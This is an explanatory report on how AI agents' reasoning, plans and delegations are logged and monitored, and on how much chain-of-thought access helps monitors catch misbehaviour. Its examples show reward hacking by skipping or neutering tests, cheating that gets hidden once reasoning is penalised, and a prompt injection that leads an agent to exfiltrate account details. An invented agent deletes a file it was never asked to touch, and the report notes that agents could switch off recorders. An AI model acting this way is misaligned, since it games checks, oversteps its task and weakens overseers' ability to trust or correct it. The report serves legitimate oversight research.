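# What AI agents' reasoning and planning traces show monitors, and what is lost when they are not logged

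## How an AI agent works and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, picks an action such as running a command or searching the web, receives the result and picks another action, until it gives a final reply. People use agents to write and debug software, do research and handle office work that once needed a person at every step.

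An agent produces far more text than its user reads, including reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other agents. The stored record of a run is its *trace*, which may hold all of this text or very little of it. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that reads traces and flags suspicious behaviour. It might look for a user who wants help with a crime, an agent that cheats on its task, or text from a third party that has diverted the agent from its work. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour from the material it receives. An *action-only monitor* receives the agent's actions and outputs but none of its reasoning. Some material is lost before any monitor can read it because of how agents ordinarily run.

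### The agent loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its actions and stores its history. The distinction matters for record-keeping because the model keeps nothing of a run between calls. It seems to remember earlier steps only because the harness has sent them again.

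Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles the input: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the current folder, and the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that sets how much weight the model should give it.
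2. The harness sends this input to the model. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action, before the reply the user sees.
3. The model then outputs either a final reply or a *tool call*, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
4. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the call and adds both the call and its result to the end of the input.
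5. The harness sends the longer input back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, describes a short agent run. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, then reports that all three pass. The developer's program can handle every message in that sequence or only the last one, which contains the final text, the cost and a session number.

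Codex's harness adds new material to the end of the model's input and leaves the earlier part unchanged, so each input contains the whole of the previous one. Until the history gets too long, the latest input is therefore a record of nearly everything the model has read and done.

### Plans, subagents, memory and compaction

Many agents write a *plan* before they act. In Codex, the model can write its plan by calling a dedicated tool, `update_plan`, which puts the list of steps in the log alongside the commands. An agent that plans only in its chain of thought leaves no such entry.

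An agent can split a task into smaller tasks, which is called *decomposition*, and it often hands these to *subagents*, which are agents it starts for the purpose. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts without its parent's conversation, works from a prompt the parent writes, and returns only its final message. Its searches, failed attempts and reasoning stay in a separate file.

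Some agents also have *stored memory*, files that they write in one session and read in another. Anthropic lets developers give a subagent a lasting memory folder, and the harness loads the start of the main memory file into the subagent's instructions. Text saved to that file weeks ago may therefore affect what the subagent does today.

Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a history approaches the limit, the harness performs *compaction*, which replaces the earlier history with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, point out that harnesses often keep the full history in storage but stop sending it to the model. Going back to it each time would be slow and expensive. In their example, summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces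 of words) afresh for a single query costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Each later compaction therefore works from the previous summary. From the first compaction onwards, the model can read only a shortened history, so anyone who wants to explain a late decision needs both that version and the full one.

### Four levels of access to reasoning

Tool calls must reach the harness in readable form so that it can execute them, but the model's reasoning does not have to. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels at which an observer might access that reasoning, ordered by distance from the model's computation.

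**Internal activations** are the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it produces each word. Researchers can train simple classifiers on them, or alter them and see whether the output changes. Both methods require access to the model itself, which normally only the developer has. If the developer has published the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can inspect it. Li and colleagues used open-weight models.

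**The raw written trace** is the chain of thought exactly as the model produced it. Whoever runs the model has this trace, which means the provider for a closed model and the operator for an open-weight one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trace is valuable because of how these models are built. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves through a fixed number of layers, and the model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down as text and reading it again. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point. The paper acknowledges that this shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and that the incriminating part could be somewhere else. Even a complete trace can be low in *faithfulness*,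 which is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation behind a result.

**The provider's summary**, or *reasoning summary*, is a shortened account of the chain of thought that the provider returns in place of the original. Companies that build agents on closed models often get only this summary. In Bolin's examples from Codex, the harness on the customer's machine receives a summary and an *encrypted reasoning block*. The harness stores the block and sends it back with the next request, but only the provider's server can decrypt it. A customer can therefore have a full file of its agent's run and be unable to read the reasoning in it.

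**The explanation shown to the user** is the final answer or report. Everyone involved can read it, but it is the least direct record of the agent's computation.

Li and colleagues argue that each step down this ladder can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that would help a monitor judge how sure the model was, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A user-facing explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for accuracy. This is plausible, but their experiments covered only activations and raw traces, so they did not measure how much a monitor loses when it sees only a summary.

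### Watching a run and investigating it afterwards

A monitor can read an agent's records while the agent works, or an investigator can read them after something has gone wrong, but one good log may not be enough for both uses.

To prevent harm, a live monitor has to receive a tool call before the harness executes it. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated system that reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags suspicious cases, so that the operator can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further. Anthropic lets developers add a check of this kind through a hook, which is their own code that runs before each tool call and can reject it. The check needs the pending action, some information about the task and, if available, the reasoning that led to the action. It doesn't need to store any of these for long, but it has to reach a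 verdict quickly, before the results of the action are known.

An investigator has time and hindsight but can use only the records someone kept. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators need these to tell whether the fault lay in the system, such as its training or harness, in the context, such as a web page with hidden instructions, or in the agent's misunderstanding of the request. Any of these can cause the same visible damage, but each needs a different fix. Public databases of AI incidents seldom help because they rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

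*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, the whole path that led to the harmful state, because causes can occur many steps before the damage. It warns that text which manipulated the agent may exist only before or during the run. It also notes that a six-month minimum for keeping logs may expire before anyone notices an attack planted gradually. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

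*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that logging systems commonly record inputs and outputs but record reasoning, permissions and the links between agents less consistently.

### An invented example: the payments report

In this made-up example, a company's June payments report shows a total €41,200 higher than the bank's figure, and an employee asks an agent to find out why.

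The agent writes a three-step plan: compare the report with the bank's records, check how the reporting script collects its data, then explain the difference. It gives the first two steps to subagents. One reports that fourteen payments to a single supplier appear twice. The other reports that the script adds up every file in an import folder and that two files cover the same payments. The agent then opens a document in which the supplier says it has reissued its June file and that customers should delete the older version. The history is now close to the model's limit, so the harness compacts it. A few steps later the agent deletes the older file, runs the report again and replies: "The report counted fourteen payments twice. I have fixed the cause, and the total now matches the bank's."

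A week later an auditor asks for the managers' approvals of those fourteen payments. They were in the deleted file and nowhere else.

What the auditor can find out depends on how the company set up its logging. The table is for a setup where "tool calls" include their results, and only the fullest setting keeps the subagents' separate files and the harness's record of the compaction.

| Part of the run | Final answer only | Tool calls only | Tool calls and reasoning summaries | Everything |
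|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | No | Yes, if the agent used a plan tool | Yes, if the agent used a plan tool; otherwise perhaps in outline | Yes |
| The subagents' instructions and final messages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The subagents' own work | No | No | No | Yes |
| The supplier's document | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The compaction, with the text before and after it | No | No | No | Yes |
| The deletion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
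| The written reasoning behind the deletion | No | No | In the provider's shortened version | In full |

If the auditor sees only the final answer, they have no reason to suspect the agent. Everything in the reply is accurate, and it does not mention a file.

The tool calls include the delete command, with a time and a file name. The supplier's sentence about deleting the older version appears a few entries earlier, but the subagent's report of two overlapping files also comes before the deletion and would explain it equally well. A log of actions cannot show which one prompted the deletion. If it was the supplier's sentence, a stranger's text led the agent to destroy a company record. If it was the subagent's report, the agent went beyond its task with no outside prompting, since the employee had asked only for an explanation.

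Suppose the reasoning summary next to the deletion reads: "Removing the outdated June file so that the totals match." This gives the auditor a purpose for the deletion, and the word "outdated" points towards the supplier's document. Nothing in the sentence suggests that the agent had doubts.

The full record, however, shows that the subagent that examined the folder noticed that only the older file contained a column of approvals, but left this out of its final message. Before the compaction, the main agent had written that the supplier's request did not come from the user and that it should ask before deleting anything. The summary that replaced its history reduced this to "older June file obsolete, remove". In its raw reasoning just before the deletion, the agent cited only that line. The supplier's document played a part, but the company should look at what its subagents leave out and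 how its harness writes summaries before it tries blocking such documents.

A live monitor could have prevented the loss without seeing the agent's reasoning, by blocking every delete command in the finance folder until a person approved it. Once the file is gone, a complete trace can explain the deletion, but it can restore the approvals recorded in the file only if a tool call happened to print them.

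## What logging systems can capture of reasoning, plans and delegation

In the payments example, only the fullest log contained enough information to explain the deletion. A log can include reasoning, plans and delegations only if its format has a place for them and the recorder is placed somewhere they pass through. Researchers have published many designs for logs that record more than commands and results. Most of these designs have got no further than a prototype, and researchers have mostly measured their speed rather than whether the logs help anyone catch a misbehaving agent.

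### Spans and the AgentOps hierarchy

Most agent logs are structured like the traces that engineers use to follow one request through many servers. The basic unit is the *span*, a record of a single operation. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) lists a span's possible contents as a name, a start time, a duration, the operation's inputs and outputs, any errors, and metrics such as the number of tokens used. A span also includes the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. These identifiers link the spans into a tree with the user's request at its root.

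Dong and colleagues examined 17 existing tools and drew up a hierarchy of the spans that an agent needs. These are the main ones, with examples from the payments report:

| Span | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The information the agent reasoned from, any rules it applied, and its conclusion | Whether to act on the supplier's request |
| Planning | The goal, the constraints and earlier plans | The three-step plan |
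| Workflow | The tasks that carry out a plan, and which depend on which | Two checks, then an explanation |
| Task | One task's description, status and result | Comparing the report with the bank's records |
| Tool | The tool's name, version and settings | The delete command |
| Model call | The model's name, version and settings | Each request to the model |

The planning span has a field for earlier plans but none for why a plan changed, and no span records one agent handing work to another. Filling in the reasoning span requires someone to sort an agent's thinking into information, rules and a conclusion, but a chain of thought doesn't come divided that way. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed links between steps, and they leave building a tool and trying the hierarchy on real cases to future work.

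### How AgentTrace records a running agent

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) introduces a Python package that produces such logs. The package sorts events into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to methods (named functions) in the agent's own code. The cognitive surface covers prompts, model replies, and any reasoning or plans that the package can extract from them. The contextual surface covers the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

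A developer does not have to rewrite the agent to use it. When the program starts, AgentTrace replaces each public method with a wrapper that looks the same to the rest of the code. Each time the agent calls the method, the wrapper does the following:

1. It assigns a span number, attaches the number of the trace, and records the start of the call with a summary of its arguments.
2. It runs the original method.
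3. It searches the result for a marked section of reasoning, such as text between "thinking" tags. If it finds one, it logs that text as a cognitive event and passes on the answer without it.
4. It records the duration and a summary of the result. If the method failed, it records the error and passes it on.

AgentTrace captures the contextual surface by altering common Python libraries so that they log their web requests and database queries. These entries share the trace number, so a query appears in the same tree as the method that led to it.

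The third step works only if readable reasoning reaches the agent's program. If the provider returns an encrypted block, there is no marked text to find, so the log contains no cognitive event for that call. The package also stores summaries and excerpts where an investigator might want the full text. If logging fails, the agent keeps running, which suits a business but can leave a gap in the log. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, but they report no timings and no test of whether the logs improve detection.

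### Reasoning is the part that logs most often lack

In their survey, Wang and colleagues found 16 studies mainly about how to record agent logs. In discussing these studies, they cite as examples five approaches that record whole runs, five that record single calls to a model or tool, and five that record communication between agents or other components. They cite only two that record explicit reasoning, AgentTrace and the Agent Execution Record (a design from Oracle engineers). The groups overlap, and the counts are minimums because they include only the cited examples. ProMCP, one of the five communication loggers, tracks requests between an agent's software and its tool servers rather than messages between agents.

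The survey counts a log as capturing reasoning only if it contains a plan or rationale that the agent expressed. Prompts and replies alone do not count. According to Wang and colleagues, the gap arises because a recorder can capture inputs and outputs by observing the agent, while some other part of the system has to expose reasoning and permissions.

Communication between agents is difficult to trace because, even if each agent keeps a perfect log of its own work, an investigator may be unable to match a request in one log with the work in the other. For example, in a sample entry in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a planning agent splits a refund request into a policy check, a refund and a verification. The entry describes the split in one sentence, without identifiers for the three parts, so a person can guess which later entry belongs to which part, but a program cannot do so reliably.

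### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for software logs that many monitoring products can read. Its conventions for generative AI fix the names and meanings of fields, so that logs from different agents are comparable. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of a model call, called a span, to include the type of operation and the provider, and recommends including token counts. Instructions, messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls are optional, and logging software should not capture them unless the developer asks for them. The stated reason is that this text is often large and sensitive. Developers who want it can either put it in the span or store it separately, with its own access controls, and put a reference in the span.

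The format has a place for reasoning. OpenTelemetry's Python code defines a type of message content for "reasoning/thinking content received from the model", but the default setting for all content is `NO_CONTENT`. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes a release that added a count of reasoning tokens. A log could therefore show that the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it deleted the June file, but include none of the text.

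The default log would not include the file's name, because the name is an argument of the tool call. If the agent deleted the file through a general tool for running commands, as coding agents often do, the log would show only that it ran a command. That is less than the auditor had in the "tool calls only" column of the earlier table.

Plans were added to the standard only recently. In April 2026 a contributor's proposal, *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026), suggested a separate span for planning, with its own duration, error status and parent. The proposal added no new fields, so it had no place for a plan's version number or the reason for a revision. By August the conventions included the planning operation, according to a guide from TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure software. They were still marked "Development",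 which means they may change.

Turning on logging for all the optional content would help, but it would not connect a decision with its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads an out-of-date memory at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. A full log contains both steps, but an investigator still has to work out that one caused the other.

### Asking the agent to record its reasons

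The Agent Execution Record, described in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026), is meant to store that connection while the agent works. At each step, the agent fills in three fields: its intent in choosing the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion changes what it will do next.

In their example, an agent investigates a database failure, starting with a plan of four checks. The second check shows that one machine has stopped accepting connections, so the agent drops the remaining checks and writes a new plan to examine that machine. The record of the new plan lists the version it replaces and the step that prompted the change.

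Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct this information afterwards. For example, two agents might run the same check on the database, one because it is working through the system layer by layer and the other because it has recognised a code in the error message. Their tool calls would be identical, and neither model's reply would have to mention the reason.

The agent writes this account itself, and Vispute and Kadam accept that the agent may invent a tidy reason after the fact or fill the fields with plausible text that means little. They partly address this by recording its actions independently. One recorder sits between the agent and its tools, another logs shell commands, and a third watches for changes to files. After the run, a program compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates a score between 0 and 1. This could catch a case like one they describe,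 in which an agent reported a search in Montreal but had sent a request for Ashburn. It cannot show that a stated reason was the real one.

The Agent Execution Record has a reference implementation, but the paper presents its evaluation as a plan for future work. The paper's only figures are estimates for a hypothetical ten-step investigation, which would take up 25 to 130 KB as an Agent Execution Record and about 560 KB as a series of saved states. Investigations with several agents would need another record to link the individual ones, and the paper leaves that to future work too.

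### A minimal record for delegation and changes of plan

Other designs supply some of the missing fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for requests between agents, with identifiers for the caller, the agent called, the task and the parent span. The record's outcome field holds one word, such as "completed", and there is no field for the text of the instruction or the answer. In the payments example, the auditor would learn only that both subagents had "completed" their tasks. *SARC* (2026) calls for each entry to distinguish the person who asked for an action, the agent that planned it and the agent that carried it out, and to name the authority they acted under.

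A span's parent is not enough to identify who delegated a task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that one delegation can produce several traces, for instance if a subagent stops and starts again, and that one trace can contain work for several delegations. The record therefore needs separate identifiers for delegations.

The table shows a short record that combines these ideas, filled in for two moments in the payments example: when the main agent gave a subagent the second step of its plan, and when it decided to delete the file.

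| Field | Delegation | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | D2 | P2 |
| Parent | Main agent | Plan version 1 |
| Child | Subagent 2 | Plan version 2 |
| Instruction passed | "Check how the reporting script collects its data." | "Delete the older June file, run the report again, reply to the employee." |
| Plan version | 1, step 2 | 2, replacing 1 |
| Cause | The employee's request, through plan version 1 | The line "older June file obsolete, remove" in the compaction summary |
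| Result returned | "The script adds up every file in the import folder. Two files cover the same payments." | The report's total matches the bank's figure |

With P2, the auditor could trace the delete command back to the line in the summary. If the harness had kept the older history, the auditor could then find the agent's note that it should ask before deleting anything. P2 also makes the change of purpose easy to see, because version 1 ends with an explanation and version 2 contains a deletion that nobody requested. A live monitor could have compared the two versions before the command ran.

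A log can show how a plan changed only if it keeps the earlier versions. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that systems should log each plan revision and each human intervention as a permanent event, because a screen that shows only the current plan hides how it came about. This is a position paper, and they have not tested the idea.

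D2 would help less with the missing approvals, because the "result returned" field holds only the subagent's final message, which did not mention them. The record would also need a pointer to the subagent's own trace, which would help only if the company still had that trace.

The harness can fill in most of these fields without asking the agent because it passes on the instructions and results, but the agent usually has to supply the cause of a plan change. In P2, the agent could instead have given the cause as "two files cover the same payments". That is true and appears earlier in the log, but the auditor would have looked in the wrong place. The harness can at least check that the text the agent cites was in the model's input when the agent made the decision. The record should also show whether the agent or the harness supplied each cause.

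When agents belong to different companies, one company's harness cannot verify the whole delegation chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes schemes in which each participant digitally signs its part of the record, so that it is hard for the participant to deny that part later. These schemes require every participant to cooperate, which an operator cannot always enforce when the systems come from different makers.

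### Where to put the recorder

Where a recorder runs determines what it can capture and how easily the agent could interfere with it. In a small Python agent, the agent's code and the harness may be one program. Larger systems often run the agent's commands separately from the harness, which helps protect the log.

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
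| Agent's own process | Method calls, prompts, replies and any readable reasoning | What other programs do once the agent has started them | Yes, if it can run code in that process or write to the log files |
| Harness | The model's full input, tool calls and results, subagents' instructions, memory and compaction | What a command does after it starts, and reasoning the provider withholds | Yes, if its commands have the same file permissions as the harness |
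| Model interface | Every request to the model and every reply | Whether the harness ran a tool call, and what happened next | Not easily if the recorder is on another machine, but it might reach a model by another route |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections | Plans, reasons and anything that happens on other machines | Usually only with administrator rights |

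A customer's recorder at the model interface receives no more of the reasoning than the harness does. The harness is the natural place to log delegation and compaction, because it performs both and can record the text before and after.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined the lower two positions in the table. They argue that a single shell command can escape a recorder inside the agent's program. An operating-system recorder would capture that command, but nobody could tell from its record whether a script was normal or malicious without also knowing what the agent was trying to do.

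AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One reads the messages between the agent and the model at the points where the machine encrypts and decrypts them. Another records when the agent, or any program it has started, launches a process, opens a file or connects to a network. AgentSight links these events to the model's replies by looking for events that follow a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both. A second language model checks the combined record for signs of suspicious behavior.

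In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file containing account details to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the sequence as a likely attack. Zheng and colleagues also used AgentSight to find an agent stuck repeating a failed search, and to follow six coding agents that were delaying one another. These demonstrations each cover a single case, give no false alarm rate, and did not test an agent that was trying to avoid the recorder.

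In the payments example, AgentSight would probably link the deletion to the model's reply that triggered it, but its time window would be too short to include the supplier's document. It also could not read an encrypted reasoning block, because it removes the encryption that protects messages on the network but not the provider's own encryption of the reasoning.

Vispute and Kadam propose three independent recorders, which have similar limits. They keep the logs in a folder that the agent can read but not change, and say that the agent cannot turn off the recorder of shell commands. But that recorder relies on a Bash feature that a script can normally switch off, although the command to do so should be logged. An agent that can switch off a recorder or rewrite its output can leave altered tool-call records.

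### Protecting the log, and what it costs

One common protection is a *hash chain*, in which each record includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from its data. If somebody changes or removes an old record, the later hashes no longer match. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the harness add a record to such a chain whenever information moves between parts of the system. For a compaction, the record would list which of the user's constraints the summary kept or dropped, and include a pointer to the full history and a hash of that history. In the payments example, the hesitation about deleting was the agent's own note, so a list of the user's constraints might omit it, and the auditor would need the full history to find it.

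A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that also stores fingerprints on a blockchain so that outsiders can check them, but it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The system protects the records it receives, and the agent's operator must make sure it receives all of them.

The AgentSight recorder slowed the coding agent Claude Code only slightly, by an average of 2.9%, in tests by Zheng and colleagues. They ran each of three tasks three times with the recorder and three times without. The slowdown ranged from 0.4% for compiling a program to 4.9% for writing code. The 4.9% was a difference of about one second on a 23-second task, and some of it may be chance, since a model's speed varies from run to run.

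*AuditWeave* (2026) reports about 44,600 hash-chained records a second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times slower than adding an entry to an unprotected list, but negligible beside a model call, which typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Checking content takes longer. Scanning an action before the agent takes it added 8.3 milliseconds in one system, and some checks need an extra model call.

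The time that logging takes is therefore a weak reason to leave reasoning, plans and delegations out of a log. Storage and privacy are harder problems. A 512-byte record can hold the fingerprint of a long history but not the history itself, so the operator still has to store the text somewhere and decide who may read it.

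## Experiments on what monitors gain from reading reasoning

To test whether recording an agent's reasoning improves detection, researchers compare how much misbehaviour monitors catch when they can read the reasoning with how much they catch when they see only the agent's actions. Reasoning helps in most of these comparisons, but the size of the gain varies with the agent, the task and the scoring method.

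### Cheating in coding tasks, and penalties for "bad thoughts"

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported an early comparison. Baker and colleagues were training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. In each task, the agent received a partly written program and was instructed to make all its tests pass. The agent could write the missing code, or it could *reward hack*, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by making the program skip its tests.

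The monitor was another language model, GPT-4o, with a simple prompt. One version read only the agent's commands and code changes, and the other also read its chain of thought. The second version caught nearly every hack that the first did, as well as many that the first missed. The agent often made its hacks easy to spot by writing phrases such as "Let's hack" in its chain of thought. OpenAI expected the gap to widen as agents write more code, because a bug planted among 10,000 new lines is hard to find from the code alone.

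The researchers then used the monitor in training and lowered the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. The agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated in some runs, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating. In one run without the penalty, the agent wrote that it would skip all the tests, and did so. In a run with the penalty, it wrote about several possible repairs and then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing.

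The monitor in the penalty experiment read only the chain of thought. A monitor that also read the code changes could have seen the altered test. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty removed evidence of cheating from the reasoning, but not that the cheating became undetectable by other means.

OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on chains of thought. It later discovered that it had accidentally graded them while training several of its models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Nobody has established how much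 pressure a model can undergo before its reasoning stops being useful to a monitor.

### Three kinds of monitorability test

The coding study covered one type of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much broader suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some use ordinary tasks in which the agent does nothing wrong. Others test for sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user), bias about characteristics such as race and gender, or misbehaviour such as lying and cheating. The suite has three kinds of test.

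An *intervention test* changes one thing in the agent's input or surroundings and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour. In the payments example, researchers could run the agent many times with the supplier's sentence about deleting the older file and many times without it. If the agent deletes the file more often with the sentence, the sentence must have caused some of the deletions, and the monitor should find evidence of that in the reasoning. The auditor, who had only a log of actions, could not tell whether the sentence had caused the deletion.

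A *process test* uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the solutions in advance. When the agent gets the right answer, the monitor has to identify the steps that led to it.

An *outcome-property test* uses a property that researchers can check from the agent's output. For example, they might give an agent a coding task with limits that no honest solution can meet. If the agent passes anyway, the monitor should report that it cheated. This kind of test is closest to how monitors are used in practice.

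A chain of thought can score well on all three without being a complete account of the model's computation. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an agent doing long multiplication, which may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning is then not perfectly faithful, but a monitor that also knows this fact can still follow the working.

### How g-mean² works

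The suite's main score is *g-mean²*, the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears a case that doesn't. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A monitor that flags every run scores zero on this metric because it clears none of the honest ones. Some other measures would give it a high score. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about the metric, gives an example in which 99.9% of cases are positive. A monitor that flags everything then scores about 0.999 on F1, a common measure that doesn't count the negative cases a monitor correctly clears.

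Intervention tests need a longer formula, because researchers cannot tell which individual runs the change affected. The agent might have deleted the file in some of them anyway. They can only estimate the smallest share of deletions that the sentence must have caused, called R:

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of deletion with the sentence and p₀ is the rate without it. A useful monitor should attribute at least this share of the deletions to the sentence, so the formula divides the monitor's flag rate by R, up to a maximum of 1:

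g-mean² = min(1, flag rate ÷ R) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

TNR₁ covers runs in which the sentence was present but the agent did not delete the file, and TNR₀ covers all runs without the sentence. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that using both prevents a monitor from scoring well just by raising no false alarms when the sentence is absent.

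The figures below are invented, with 100 runs of each kind:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions with the sentence (p₁) | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Deletions without it (p₀) | 20 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Smallest share the sentence caused (R) | (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Deletions the monitor attributes to the sentence (flag rate) | 48 of 80 | 0.60 |
| Adjusted true positive rate | 0.60 ÷ 0.75 | 0.80 |
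| Correctly cleared: sentence present, no deletion (TNR₁) | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Correctly cleared: sentence absent (TNR₀) | 90 of 100 | 0.90 |
| g-mean² | 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.90) | 0.72 |

The adjusted rate of 0.80 favors the monitor. The sentence must have caused at least 60 of the 80 deletions, and the formula assumes that all 48 flags were among those 60.

### What the suite found

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did substantially better than action-only monitors in almost every setting, according to OpenAI's research summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Most of the leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". One clear exception was Scruples, a sycophancy test on which scores were very low.

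Other researchers have found a similar gap. *Value Leakage* (2026) used g-mean² to measure whether a monitor could tell that a model's values had biased its answers. The score was much lower for every model when the monitor saw only the reply to the user. Models rarely disclosed the bias in those replies. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), reasoning helped the monitor when an agent mentioned a secret task in its chain of thought but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The researchers still chose action-only monitoring as their main method because an operator may not have the reasoning or be able to trust it.

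Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI therefore tried to get more reasoning from an agent after it had finished, by asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The agent still had its original reasoning in its input. Monitors improved when they could read the new chain of thought, especially if the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time. They improved less when they saw only the agent's answer, which suggests that the agents disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers. OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls these results preliminary.

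**Model size.** A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it may need to write down less of its thinking. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models, varying the computing power used in *pretraining* (the initial training on large amounts of data) over a hundredfold range, and then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, using the smaller model this way takes more computing at run time and perhaps slightly lowers capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

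**Reinforcement learning.** Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then changed little. Two runs are not enough to show that further training is safe, and OpenAI has since reported lower monitorability for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked g-mean² during reinforcement learning in two other models. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret that work as showing that reinforcement learning can improve monitorability, but that the effect depends heavily on the training data.

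More capable models generally made better monitors, as did models that reasoned longer about what they read. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent, monitoring improved faster with longer reasoning when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. This matters because an operator may want to use a weaker model it trusts to monitor a stronger one it doesn't.

### METR's test of hidden side tasks

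METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, built a prototype called SHUSHCAST to measure whether agents can complete a side task without alerting a monitor while they appear to work on their main task. The monitor sees the main task and the record of the run, but not the instruction to do the side task.

The prototype, which METR published in January 2026, has six main tasks and nine side tasks. The main tasks include looking up an election result on Wikipedia and completing an exercise from a machine-learning course. Each side task would take a person between about ten seconds and two hours. In one, the agent copies a phrase into a file, and in another it installs software with a known security hole.

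The monitor gives each run a probability that the agent was pursuing another task. METR set the alarm threshold separately for each pair of agent and monitor, so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning therefore could not appear better just by flagging all runs more readily.

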